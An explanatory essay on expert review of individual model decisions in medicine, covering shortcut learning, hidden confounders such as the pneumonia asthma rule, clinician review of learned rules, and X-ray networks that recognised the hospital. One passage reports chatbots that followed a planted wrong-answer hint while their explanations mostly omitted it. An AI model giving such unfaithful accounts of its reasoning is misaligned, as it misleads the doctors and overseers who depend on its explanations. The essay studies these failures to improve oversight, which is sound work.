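# Expert review of individual model decisions as a safety check beyond aggregate accuracy

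## What an accuracy score leaves out and what a reviewer can add

Case-level review is an expert's judgement of a model's output for one patient or problem. For example, a radiologist might check a program's diagnosis against the scan, or a pharmacist might check a single proposed prescription. Developers more often judge a model by its aggregate accuracy, a single score over a whole test set. This score may be the share of correct answers or the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Aggregate accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but it is an average, so a model with a good score can still make bad decisions that go unnoticed for a long time.

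Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have a rare form of the disease. The model misdiagnoses 30 of those 40 and 20 of the other 960. With 50 errors in total, it is 95% accurate overall but only 25% accurate for patients with the rare form. A second model that made 60 errors, spread evenly across all patients, would be less accurate overall but far safer for those 40.

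### Three faults behind a good score

The hospital model's errors cluster in a subgroup. Its developers could have scored the rare form separately if someone had recorded which patients had it, but often nobody has. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named this problem, which arises because the labels in medical datasets are coarse and each covers unrecognised kinds of case. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the failing groups do not always correspond to the patient information most readily available to developers.

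Ordinary test sets also hold few of the patients who matter most. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, studied models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care readings. Deaths made up 13.2% of the 21,139 records in one of their datasets, and the usual test set was 15% of those records. They therefore created test cases by taking the records of survivors with healthy readings, moving one or more vital signs into dangerous ranges, and labelling the results from the medical literature or a doctor's judgement. The models missed 66% of the injuries. One model predicted a near-zero risk of death for a patient whose responses on a standard coma scale indicated a severe injury.

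These cases are artificial. A real patient with one failing vital sign and everything else normal is probably uncommon, so 66% does not estimate how often such a model would fail on a ward. But it is good evidence of weaknesses that a conventional test set missed because it had too few such cases.

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, usually because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no sound connection with the task. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of newsgroup posts. It scored 94.0% on messages outside its training set. When they examined individual predictions, they found that the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either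 subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Ribeiro and colleagues then collected web pages on the same two subjects, on which the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the spurious words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing by test score would therefore have meant picking the classifier that generalized worse. They also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis.

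Predictions can also be accurate, for sound reasons, and still be dangerous for their intended use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of the side effects. The centre decides to keep it for those with the longest expected survival, and its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts poor survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow ones, so the centre is withholding the treatment from the patients it would help most.

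In an invented example, the two groups are equal in size, and when everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive six months. Under the new policy, the fast group goes without radiotherapy and its survival falls to 30%. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 40, which raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.70. Anyone monitoring the model sees an improvement, although one in five patients in the fast group now dies within six months but would have survived that long with radiotherapy.

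The reverse also happens. If doctors treat the patients whom a model marks as high-risk and the treatment works, the predicted heart attacks do not occur and the AUC falls. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example, in which doctors deny an artificial-lung machine to transplant patients with a low predicted chance of survival, and those patients then survive less often. A related real case is a pneumonia model that learned to count asthma as a sign of low risk.

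### Plausible and faithful explanations

An expert needs some view of the model's reasons to catch a shortcut. Many systems provide an explanation, such as a heatmap over the scan, a list of weighted symptoms, or a paragraph of reasoning. People often confuse an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it fits what experts in the field know, with its faithfulness, which is how well it describes what produced the model's output.

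*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, tests plausibility and faithfulness separately. It measures plausibility by how far a heatmap overlaps with the true site of the lesion. One test of faithfulness deletes the region that the heatmap marks as most important and checks whether the model's output changes. Another scrambles the model's learned weights and checks whether the heatmap changes, because a heatmap that stays the same does not depend on what the model learned.

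Chatbots can give explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to three commercial models from 2025. They then repeated the questions with a hint at the end, a line that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A doctor who read only an explanation that omitted the hint would see an argument for the answer but not the line that had produced it.

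Lago and colleagues imagine the opposite case, in which a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the background would be faithful, because the classifier used that region to decide, but implausible, because no radiologist looks for a tumour there.

An expert can see the fault in the model's reasoning only if the explanation is faithful. The expert finds faults by noticing where an explanation conflicts with medical knowledge, and a faithful explanation includes any bad reason the model used. If an unfaithful explanation replaces that reason with respectable medical ones, the expert has no conflict to notice.

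Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can use such a clash. They trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This result is close to a best case, because the students had machine-learning training and anybody can understand the fault once it is visible.

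In their framework, Lago and colleagues recommend checking an explanation method's plausibility before its faithfulness, and bringing in medical experts only for methods that pass both. That order makes sense for choosing a method to sell with a device. But if the model itself is flawed, a faithful method will score badly on plausibility, and a developer who followed the order literally could discard the heatmaps that would have revealed the flaw.

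Researchers usually test whether a language model's stated reasons affect its answer by removing one of them from the question and asking again. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the text matching each reasoning step and found that this changed the answer for only about 10% of steps. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models on 150 exam questions and found that 23.3% of the cited clinical concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), which they read as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

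That reading seems too strong. A good doctor with five findings pointing to the same diagnosis would also keep the diagnosis after losing any one of them, and would waver more on a hard case with thin evidence. Afolabi and colleagues concede that removing single steps can only give a lower bound. The hint experiment is better evidence because the experimenters planted the cause and knew what a faithful explanation had to include.

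*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that plausible explanations may make a model's errors harder to detect. It collects studies in which people found a model's explanation of itself persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

### What reviewers look at, and when

Reviewers can examine a model's individual outputs, its learned rules, or explanations of its individual outputs. The simplest check is to compare one output with the patient's data. A doctor can then judge whether the answer is right, but not whether the model reached it through a shortcut. Some models are simple enough for their developers to print out the learned rules, such as how many points of risk each condition adds. One bad rule may affect thousands of patients, and an expert can remove it without reviewing each case. An explanation of a single output gives reasons for only that case, and it is useful only to the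 extent that it accurately describes how the model produced the output.

*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) describes this as a choice between local explanations of one prediction and global explanations of overall behaviour, and points out that experts want both. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to build a global explanation out of local ones. Their program picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the features the model relies on most, and leaves out cases that would be repetitive. People who saw these cases were better than people who saw random ones at telling which of the two newsgroup classifiers would work better on new material.

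The value of a review depends as much on when it happens as on the material the reviewer sees. Live review takes place before the right answer is known, but also before the decision takes effect, so it can still protect the patient. An audit of past or test outputs can't do that, but the auditor usually has more time and often has the right answer or the full record. Some schemes move from live review to audits, as the prescribing pilots in Utah do in stages.

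Live review is known to be vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues that covers both overlooking a problem because the system did not raise it and following advice that should have been rejected.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was not wrong and 45.5% when it was. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure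 fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. Neither means much without the other, since a doctor who rejects everything has perfect sensitivity but also a 100% false-alarm rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, draw on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell errors from non-errors from how inclined they are to report an error. Training might improve people's ability to tell the two apart, while a stern memo from management will mostly make them more inclined to report errors, which raises both rates. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds the more basic condition that the reviewer must be able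 to detect the cue that gives the error away.

### How many cases a reviewer has to see

Let p be the share of cases in which a fault is present, and s the probability that the reviewer notices it when it is there. One randomly drawn case then exposes the fault with probability ps, and fails to expose it with probability 1 − ps. If the cases are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − ps)^n. The chance that at least one exposes the fault is therefore

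1 − (1 − ps)^n.

If a fault affects 1% of cases and a reviewer notices it half the time, the chance of exposing it in any one case, ps, is 0.005. The chance of missing it in all 200 cases of a review is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 0.37, so the chance of exposing it is about 63%. To reach 95%, the reviewer would need 598 cases, or 299 if they noticed the fault every time it occurred.

False alarms add to the work. If the same reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, the 200 cases will produce about ten false alarms and an average of one true alarm.

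Veterinarians use this arithmetic to look for disease in herds. *Prevalence of Mycobacterium avium in Slaughter Pigs Based on Serological Monitoring Results* multiplies the true prevalence by the sensitivity of the test, just as ps does, and applies the binomial distribution to 36 blood samples. *Classical Scrapie Did Not Re-occur in Goats After Cleaning and Disinfection* calculates that testing 280 goats gives a 95% chance of finding a disease present in 1% of the animals, with a test that detects 97.4% of cases. A European report, *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, explains that a search that finds nothing sets an upper limit on how common the disease can be. For the reviewer with 200 cases and a sensitivity of 50%, that limit is about 3%, so a review that finds no faults could still have missed one that affects one patient in fifty.

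The formula assumes random sampling, independent cases and a fault that is visible in a single case. Choosing cases deliberately instead of randomly can help. In the hospital example, the model errs on 75% of patients with the rare form, so an expert who suspected a problem there and reviewed ten of those patients' records would have a 99% chance of noticing at least one error, even at a sensitivity of 50%. Random sampling would require hundreds of cases to give the same chance.

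Independence may not hold. An s of 50% could mean that every reviewer notices the fault half the time, or that half of all reviewers always recognise it and the rest never do. In the second situation, a single reviewer with 200 cases has a 43% chance of finding the fault, and adding cases can't raise that chance above 50%, so adding a second reviewer would help more.

The value of s may also change as faults become rare. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and at the end of a shift. All three conditions are normal in a hospital with a reliable model.

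The assumption most likely to fail outright is that a reviewer can see the problem in a single case. In the radiotherapy example, every prediction is reasonable for the patient concerned, and the harm appears only when someone asks how the centre will use it. Clustered errors are a milder version of the problem. A random sample of 200 of the hospital's patients would contain about ten errors, six of them in people with the rare form, and a reviewer could identify all ten without noticing that most involved the rare form.

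An expert's objection also doesn't prove that a model is at fault. A reason that looks absurd to a doctor may be a real pattern that medicine has missed, and a doctor may mistakenly reject a correct answer. So four questions apply to any case in which experts reviewed a model: what was hidden, what the reviewers saw, what they caught and missed, and what confirmed the fault besides their opinion.

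## Clinicians check learned rules for pneumonia and intensive-care deaths

The pneumonia model that counted asthma as a sign of low risk came from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers wanted to cut the cost of care by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

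One of the eight was a neural network, and another was a rule learner, a program that searches the data for if-then statements. One of its rules put patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 in the low-risk group. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tuned the rule learner for this task in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, and their results show that accuracy alone was a poor guide. Their most accurate set of rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but it put 98.9% of all test patients in the low-risk group, including 422 of the 451 who died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low-risk. The set of rules that achieved this was only 44.6% accurate.

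### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The models had no input for treatment after admission, so its effect on survival appeared to be an effect of asthma. Sending asthmatic patients home because of this rule would have denied them the care that lowered their risk of death.

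Caruana worked on the original project, so this is a first-hand account, although it comes twenty years later. The 1995 and 1997 papers do not include the asthma rule, but both discuss the assumption that made it dangerous. Because the database covered only inpatients, using it to decide whom to send home meant assuming that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The researchers knew in general terms that this might be false, and the asthma rule revealed a specific group of patients for whom it was false.

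The neural network was their best model by AUC. Caruana and colleagues report that it scored 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each finding a weight and adds up the weights. This was apparently the smaller of the project's two datasets, with 2,287 patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, compared 11 models on it and also found that a neural network did best. The network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients. The 1997 paper used a different measure, the death rate among patients a model predicted would survive, and all eight models came within one percentage point of each other.

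The researchers decided that the network was too risky to use on patients. It had surely learned the asthma pattern too, but they knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They worried more about patterns that nobody had noticed. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, hospitals also treat pregnant women aggressively, so the network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. No one could read such a pattern off the network's roughly 600 weights. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

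### Why the test set rewarded the fault

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care. Suppose 6% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, 11% of other patients die, and 25% of the asthmatic patients would die if doctors sent them home. The records would show only the first two figures. A model that predicts 6% for asthmatic patients would therefore look accurate, and one that predicts 25% would look badly wrong, even though doctors need the 25% figure to decide whether to send an asthmatic patient home.

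Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model predicts that well, and it needs repair only if somebody uses it to decide what care patients get.

A doctor who saw one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the fault. If a patient's risk of death would be 10% without asthma, and the model lowers the log odds of death by 0.3 for asthma (an invented but modest amount), the score is 7.6%. Raising the log odds by 0.3 would have given 13%. A score of 7.6% wouldn't look wrong for a single patient, because dozens of other findings also went into it. A doctor might object if an asthmatic patient was plainly very ill and had a very low score. But the doctor would probably treat that as an ordinary error and admit the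 patient, and the model would make the same mistake with the next asthmatic patient.

The doctor could have exposed the rule by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and noticing that asthma lowered the predicted risk. An explanation of the score might also have exposed it, depending on the layout. For a different model, which predicts hospital readmission, Caruana and colleagues rank each patient's findings from those that raise the risk most to those that lower it most, and print the top six. Asthma would have ranked near the bottom of such a list, so it probably would not have been printed.

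### More patterns of the same kind

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a newer type of model that people can read. It has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a learned curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of findings. Because the terms are added together, an expert can see from a graph of each one how much it raises or lowers the risk. The pneumonia model had 56 terms. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On this dataset, using a readable model sacrificed little or no accuracy.

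The model again counted asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but left this for further investigation. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, the old neural network had probably learned that chest pain and heart disease were protective too. The researchers had missed this because they used a separate rule learner to infer what the network had learned, and it produced no rules about either condition. These later findings further support their decision to distrust the network.

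Some of the graphs revealed oddities in the data. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and unmeasured heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had that value. The graph for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the one at 86 might be an artefact of the model.

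An expert can repair a term by deleting it or redrawing its curve. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. Choosing the right replacement curve is harder. The expert has to rely on judgement because the data can't show how asthmatic patients would do at home, and Cooper and colleagues had already ruled out a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital because it would be unethical. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the curves for correlated features, so removing asthma might simply move some of the false reassurance to wheezing or chronic lung disease.

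### Fifteen clinicians judge 126 rules

The asthma rule was found because one of the project's models happened to be readable. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues developed a systematic way to find such rules. They asked clinicians to judge every rule in a model without seeing the death rates, then investigated the rules where the clinicians' judgments differed most from the data. They used 24,508 cases from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2008, and the model predicted death in hospital from 17 inputs.

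The rules came from an existing method called RuleFit. It first trains a large number of small decision trees, which sort patients by a few questions about their measurements. Each path through a tree then becomes a rule, such as "over 75, with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10". RuleFit combines the rules into a weighted sum,

c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₖrₖ,

where each r is 1 for patients who fit that rule and 0 for everyone else. It picks the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₖ|). The penalty makes every non-zero weight costly, so most weights end up at exactly zero and their rules drop out. About 2,000 rules went in and 126 were left. On held-out patients the model's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy for those who died and those who lived, was 74.4%, against 67.3% for a random forest.

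Fifteen clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) then reviewed the rules on a website. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges for the patients who fitted it next to those for all patients. They rated the group's risk of death on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They took 41 minutes on average. Reading even a small fraction of the 24,508 records would have taken far longer, and a reader of single records would have had the same trouble as the doctor with one pneumonia score.

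The researchers averaged the clinicians' ratings and ranked the rules by perceived risk. They also ranked the rules by actual death rate, then subtracted the perceived-risk rank from the death-rate rank. The largest negative difference was −49, which a rule would score if it ranked 40th by actual death rate and 89th by perceived risk. To check the ratings, the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by perceived risk. The actual death rate rose from each group to the next, so the ratings were mostly sound. The researchers then examined the 5% of rules with the largest differences in each direction, twelve in all.

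One of these rules identified patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how responsive a person is. The clinicians thought these patients were at much higher risk than the data indicated. The two differed because many of the patients had a breathing tube. Staff can't properly assess an intubated patient's responsiveness, and the database's maintainers confirmed that it gave all such patients the lowest possible score. Gennatas and colleagues then used a later release, MIMIC-III, to identify the intubated patients. Among patients with a low score and no tube, 28% had died, compared with 19% of the intubated patients.

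Intubation also explained why more patients died than the clinicians expected under two rules for a high ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air being breathed. The clinicians had rated these patients' risk as low because a high ratio is a sign of healthy lungs. The ratio was missing for 54% of all patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Almost none of the patients with missing values were intubated, while about 60% of those with real measurements were. A rule for ratios above 336.67 therefore excluded everyone with a filled-in value and selected mostly intubated patients. Above that threshold, 13% of the intubated patients died, compared with 4.6% of the others.

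Intubation was a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the inputs and the outcome and so distorts what a model learns. The clinicians were right about what the oxygen ratio means for a patient, but the model was using it as a proxy for intubation. A list of the model's most important inputs would not have revealed this, because a doctor would have found the list plausible. The oxygen ratio ranked first both in predicting death and in driving the clinicians' ratings.

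The researchers used the clinicians' ratings to decide where to look, but the clinicians didn't diagnose either fault. Caruana and a colleague, Sarah Tan, contributed the point about missing values from their earlier work.

### When the clinicians are wrong

A large gap between the rankings could also mean that the clinicians had misjudged the risk, and Gennatas and colleagues concluded that they had done so for several rules. Four of the twelve rules covered patients with high blood levels of urea or bilirubin, which can be signs of kidney or liver trouble, and the clinicians rated these patients' risk too low. They rated the risk too high for two other rules, which covered old people, mostly around 80, who were otherwise in fairly good condition.

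Gennatas and colleagues had no general rule for telling whether a disagreement came from bad data or a doctor's mistake. They investigated each disagreement separately, and the strength of their evidence varies. The evidence on the coma score is convincing, because the database's maintainers confirmed the coding and the death rates made sense once the researchers had separated the intubated patients. The evidence on the oxygen ratio is nearly as clear. Earlier studies had already linked high urea and bilirubin levels to death, which gave outside evidence that the data were right.

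They cite nothing similar for old age. They infer from the death rates that being over 80 does not by itself raise the risk in intensive care, and suggest that clinicians may need further training on the point. But the same reasoning would have led them to conclude from the pneumonia data that asthma is protective. Doctors don't admit 80-year-olds to intensive care at random. If they mostly admit the healthier ones, old patients in the database will do better than old patients in general, and the clinicians may have been right about old patients in general. I would count these two rules as undecided, because nothing in the data distinguishes between the two explanations.

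The last three of the twelve rules involved low heart rates and reduced coma scores, and the clinicians again expected more deaths than there were. These rules include patients with the lowest coma score, so the miscoding may explain these disagreements too. Overall, the researchers traced three of the twelve largest disagreements to faults in the data, and outside evidence showed that the clinicians were wrong in four.

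### What filtering the rules did on later data

Gennatas and colleagues also used the ratings to change the model, either by dropping the disputed rules or by making it costlier for the program to give them weight. In the general version of the second method, the penalty on each rule is proportional to

|gap between the rankings| ÷ spread of the clinicians' ratings.

Dividing by the spread reduces the penalty when the clinicians disagree, but it doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. If all fifteen underrate the danger of high urea, the spread is small and a good rule gets one of the heaviest penalties.

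Removing disputed rules still helped on later data. The researchers grouped the rules by the size of the disagreement, trained models on MIMIC-II and removed the most disputed groups one at a time. This lowered the AUC on held-out MIMIC-II patients. They then tested the models on two parts of MIMIC-III. One contained the same patients after the maintainers had rebuilt the database and recoded some variables, and the other contained new patients from 2008 to 2012. Removing the most disputed rules raised the AUC on both, but performance fell when only the 53 least disputed rules were left.

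The filtered models also needed less data. Performance levelled off at about 400 training patients for models that kept only the two least disputed groups of rules, and at about 800 for models with all the rules. With 6,400 training patients, the filtered models still had a significantly higher AUC (p = 0.001) on the later data.

A developer who relied on the original test set would have kept the bad rules. The same problem affects tuning the penalty that sets how much weight the clinicians get. Gennatas and colleagues explain that with enough tuning data from the same source as the training data, the best penalty will be zero, which means ignoring the clinicians altogether. The clinicians' input helps only on data from another place or time.

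It is less clear what the filtering protected against. The rebuilt database had different values for the same patients, and the hospital changed its record software in 2008, so even the new patients' records differed in more than treatment. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested on MIMIC-III alone. This result is consistent with the filtering guarding against quirks of record-keeping, but it is weaker evidence of protection against changes in medicine. All the patients also came from one hospital.

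### Clinicians review what an AI agent proposes

Doctors have also reviewed learned rules in later projects. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (2024), medical experts found six of seven rules reasonable and useful. Language models have since expanded the range of rules to review, because they can propose rules from doctors' free-text notes as well as from tables of measurements.

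In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe HACHI, a system from UCSF. A language model extracts key phrases from each patient's notes, and a statistical program finds the phrases that are associated with the outcome. The language model turns these into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the note mentions a loss of consciousness, and answers them for every patient. The program then builds a short list of weighted questions, swapping one in whenever it improves the AUC. After each full run, a team of clinicians and data scientists reviews the questions, their weights and the patients whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. The team then changes the instructions or the data and runs the system again.

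The first trial used data on children who came to two emergency departments after a head injury, 400 with a brain injury and 400 without. A CT scan can reveal a brain injury but exposes the child to radiation, so doctors have to decide which children need one. The team asked for a model with five questions and was surprised when the first run reached an AUC of 0.92.

Two of the five questions were faulty. One asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover only from the scan itself. The team checked the records and found that many children had come from other hospitals already diagnosed. According to *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), which discusses HACHI as a case study, the system's intermediate outputs helped by showing everyone the timing of the notes. The other faulty question asked whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale. This was a shortcut because the answer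 depends on how the doctor wrote the note, not on the child's condition. The team removed the children who already had scan results and told the system to ask only about the patient. The resulting model was better, although its AUC fell to 0.90.

In the second run, a normal coma score raised the predicted risk of brain injury, which makes no clinical sense. For the third run, the data scientists added a filter that rejected any question whose weight had the opposite sign from the one the language model predicted. The overall AUC stayed at 0.90, but when the team scored the two hospitals separately, it was 0.93 at one and 0.71 at the other, which had supplied only a quarter of the patients. Giving the hospitals equal weight in a fourth run raised the lower figure to 0.80 and left the higher one unchanged.

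Clinical knowledge mattered most in the brain-bleed case, where the records then confirmed the problem. Scoring subgroups revealed the gap between the hospitals, and that doesn't require anyone to judge a rule. For the coma-score weight, the team acted on clinical expectation alone.

The filter would have blocked the asthma rule, but it would also block a true finding that contradicts the textbooks. It relies on the language model's predictions instead of the clinicians' expectations. It also can't catch a fault when the effect is in the expected direction. A brain bleed does raise the risk of a brain injury diagnosis, so that question would have passed.

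In the second trial, on kidney injury after surgery, the first model's main fault was that it considered only the patient's characteristics. The team pointed out that the type of operation often matters more. Including it raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70, and more precise definitions raised it to 0.73. On patients from a later period, the three runs had AUCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The first model had also treated a low hematocrit, a sign of anaemia, as strongly protective. This looks odd, since doctors generally regard anaemia before surgery as a risk factor, but the team's summary of its feedback does not mention it. The hematocrit question was no longer in the model by the next run.

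UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports that the work took three or four rounds of feedback and less than eight hours. Feng and colleagues believe that a purely automated process would have missed the faults in the head-injury model. That is plausible, but they compared HACHI only with an existing clinical rule (AUC 0.75) and a one-off list of suggested risk factors (0.88), and neither comparison tests whether a second AI could have done the reviewing. All the results come from past records at one institution, and the researchers still plan to test the models in clinical settings. Each team had only one practising doctor, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a different team might have ended up with different questions.

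## Image classifiers that relied on the wrong features

The clinicians at UCSF could judge their model rule by rule because it had only 126 rules. Image classifiers have no comparable list of rules to read. The neural network that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) had almost seven million parameters, and experts have to infer what such a network has learned by observing how it behaves.

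### Networks that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from the first two sources. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. The Indiana figure is rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the drop was statistically significant.

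The internal figure was itself suspicious because the network did better on the combined test set than on either hospital's patients alone, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. This happened because AUC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients, and the two hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed it, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. In about 73% of the pairs in the combined test set, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A program that used only the hospital to rank patients would get all of those pairs right. In another 25% or so, both patients came from the same hospital, and the program would get half of those right by guessing. Its AUC would be about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this program and got 0.861.

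The researchers then tested whether networks exploit a difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on internal test data and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

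A network that the team trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which often looked different at each hospital. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

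The same thing could happen within one hospital. A network separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images in inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. An inverted X-ray is easy to spot, so they might have noticed the problem sooner if they had looked earlier. But they would have learned only that the pneumonia network could use this shortcut, and they did not test whether it did.

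### The same fault in COVID-19 models

In 2020, researchers who wanted to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays had few images, so they combined public collections. Often all the COVID-19 patients came from one collection and all the other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington called this worst-case confounding, because a network can get a perfect score just by recognising the collection. They trained networks using published methods, and accuracy fell by half on X-rays from other sources (the university's Allen School, 2021). Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that they audited hundreds of models. Heatmaps and generated images showed that the networks were responding to text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position.

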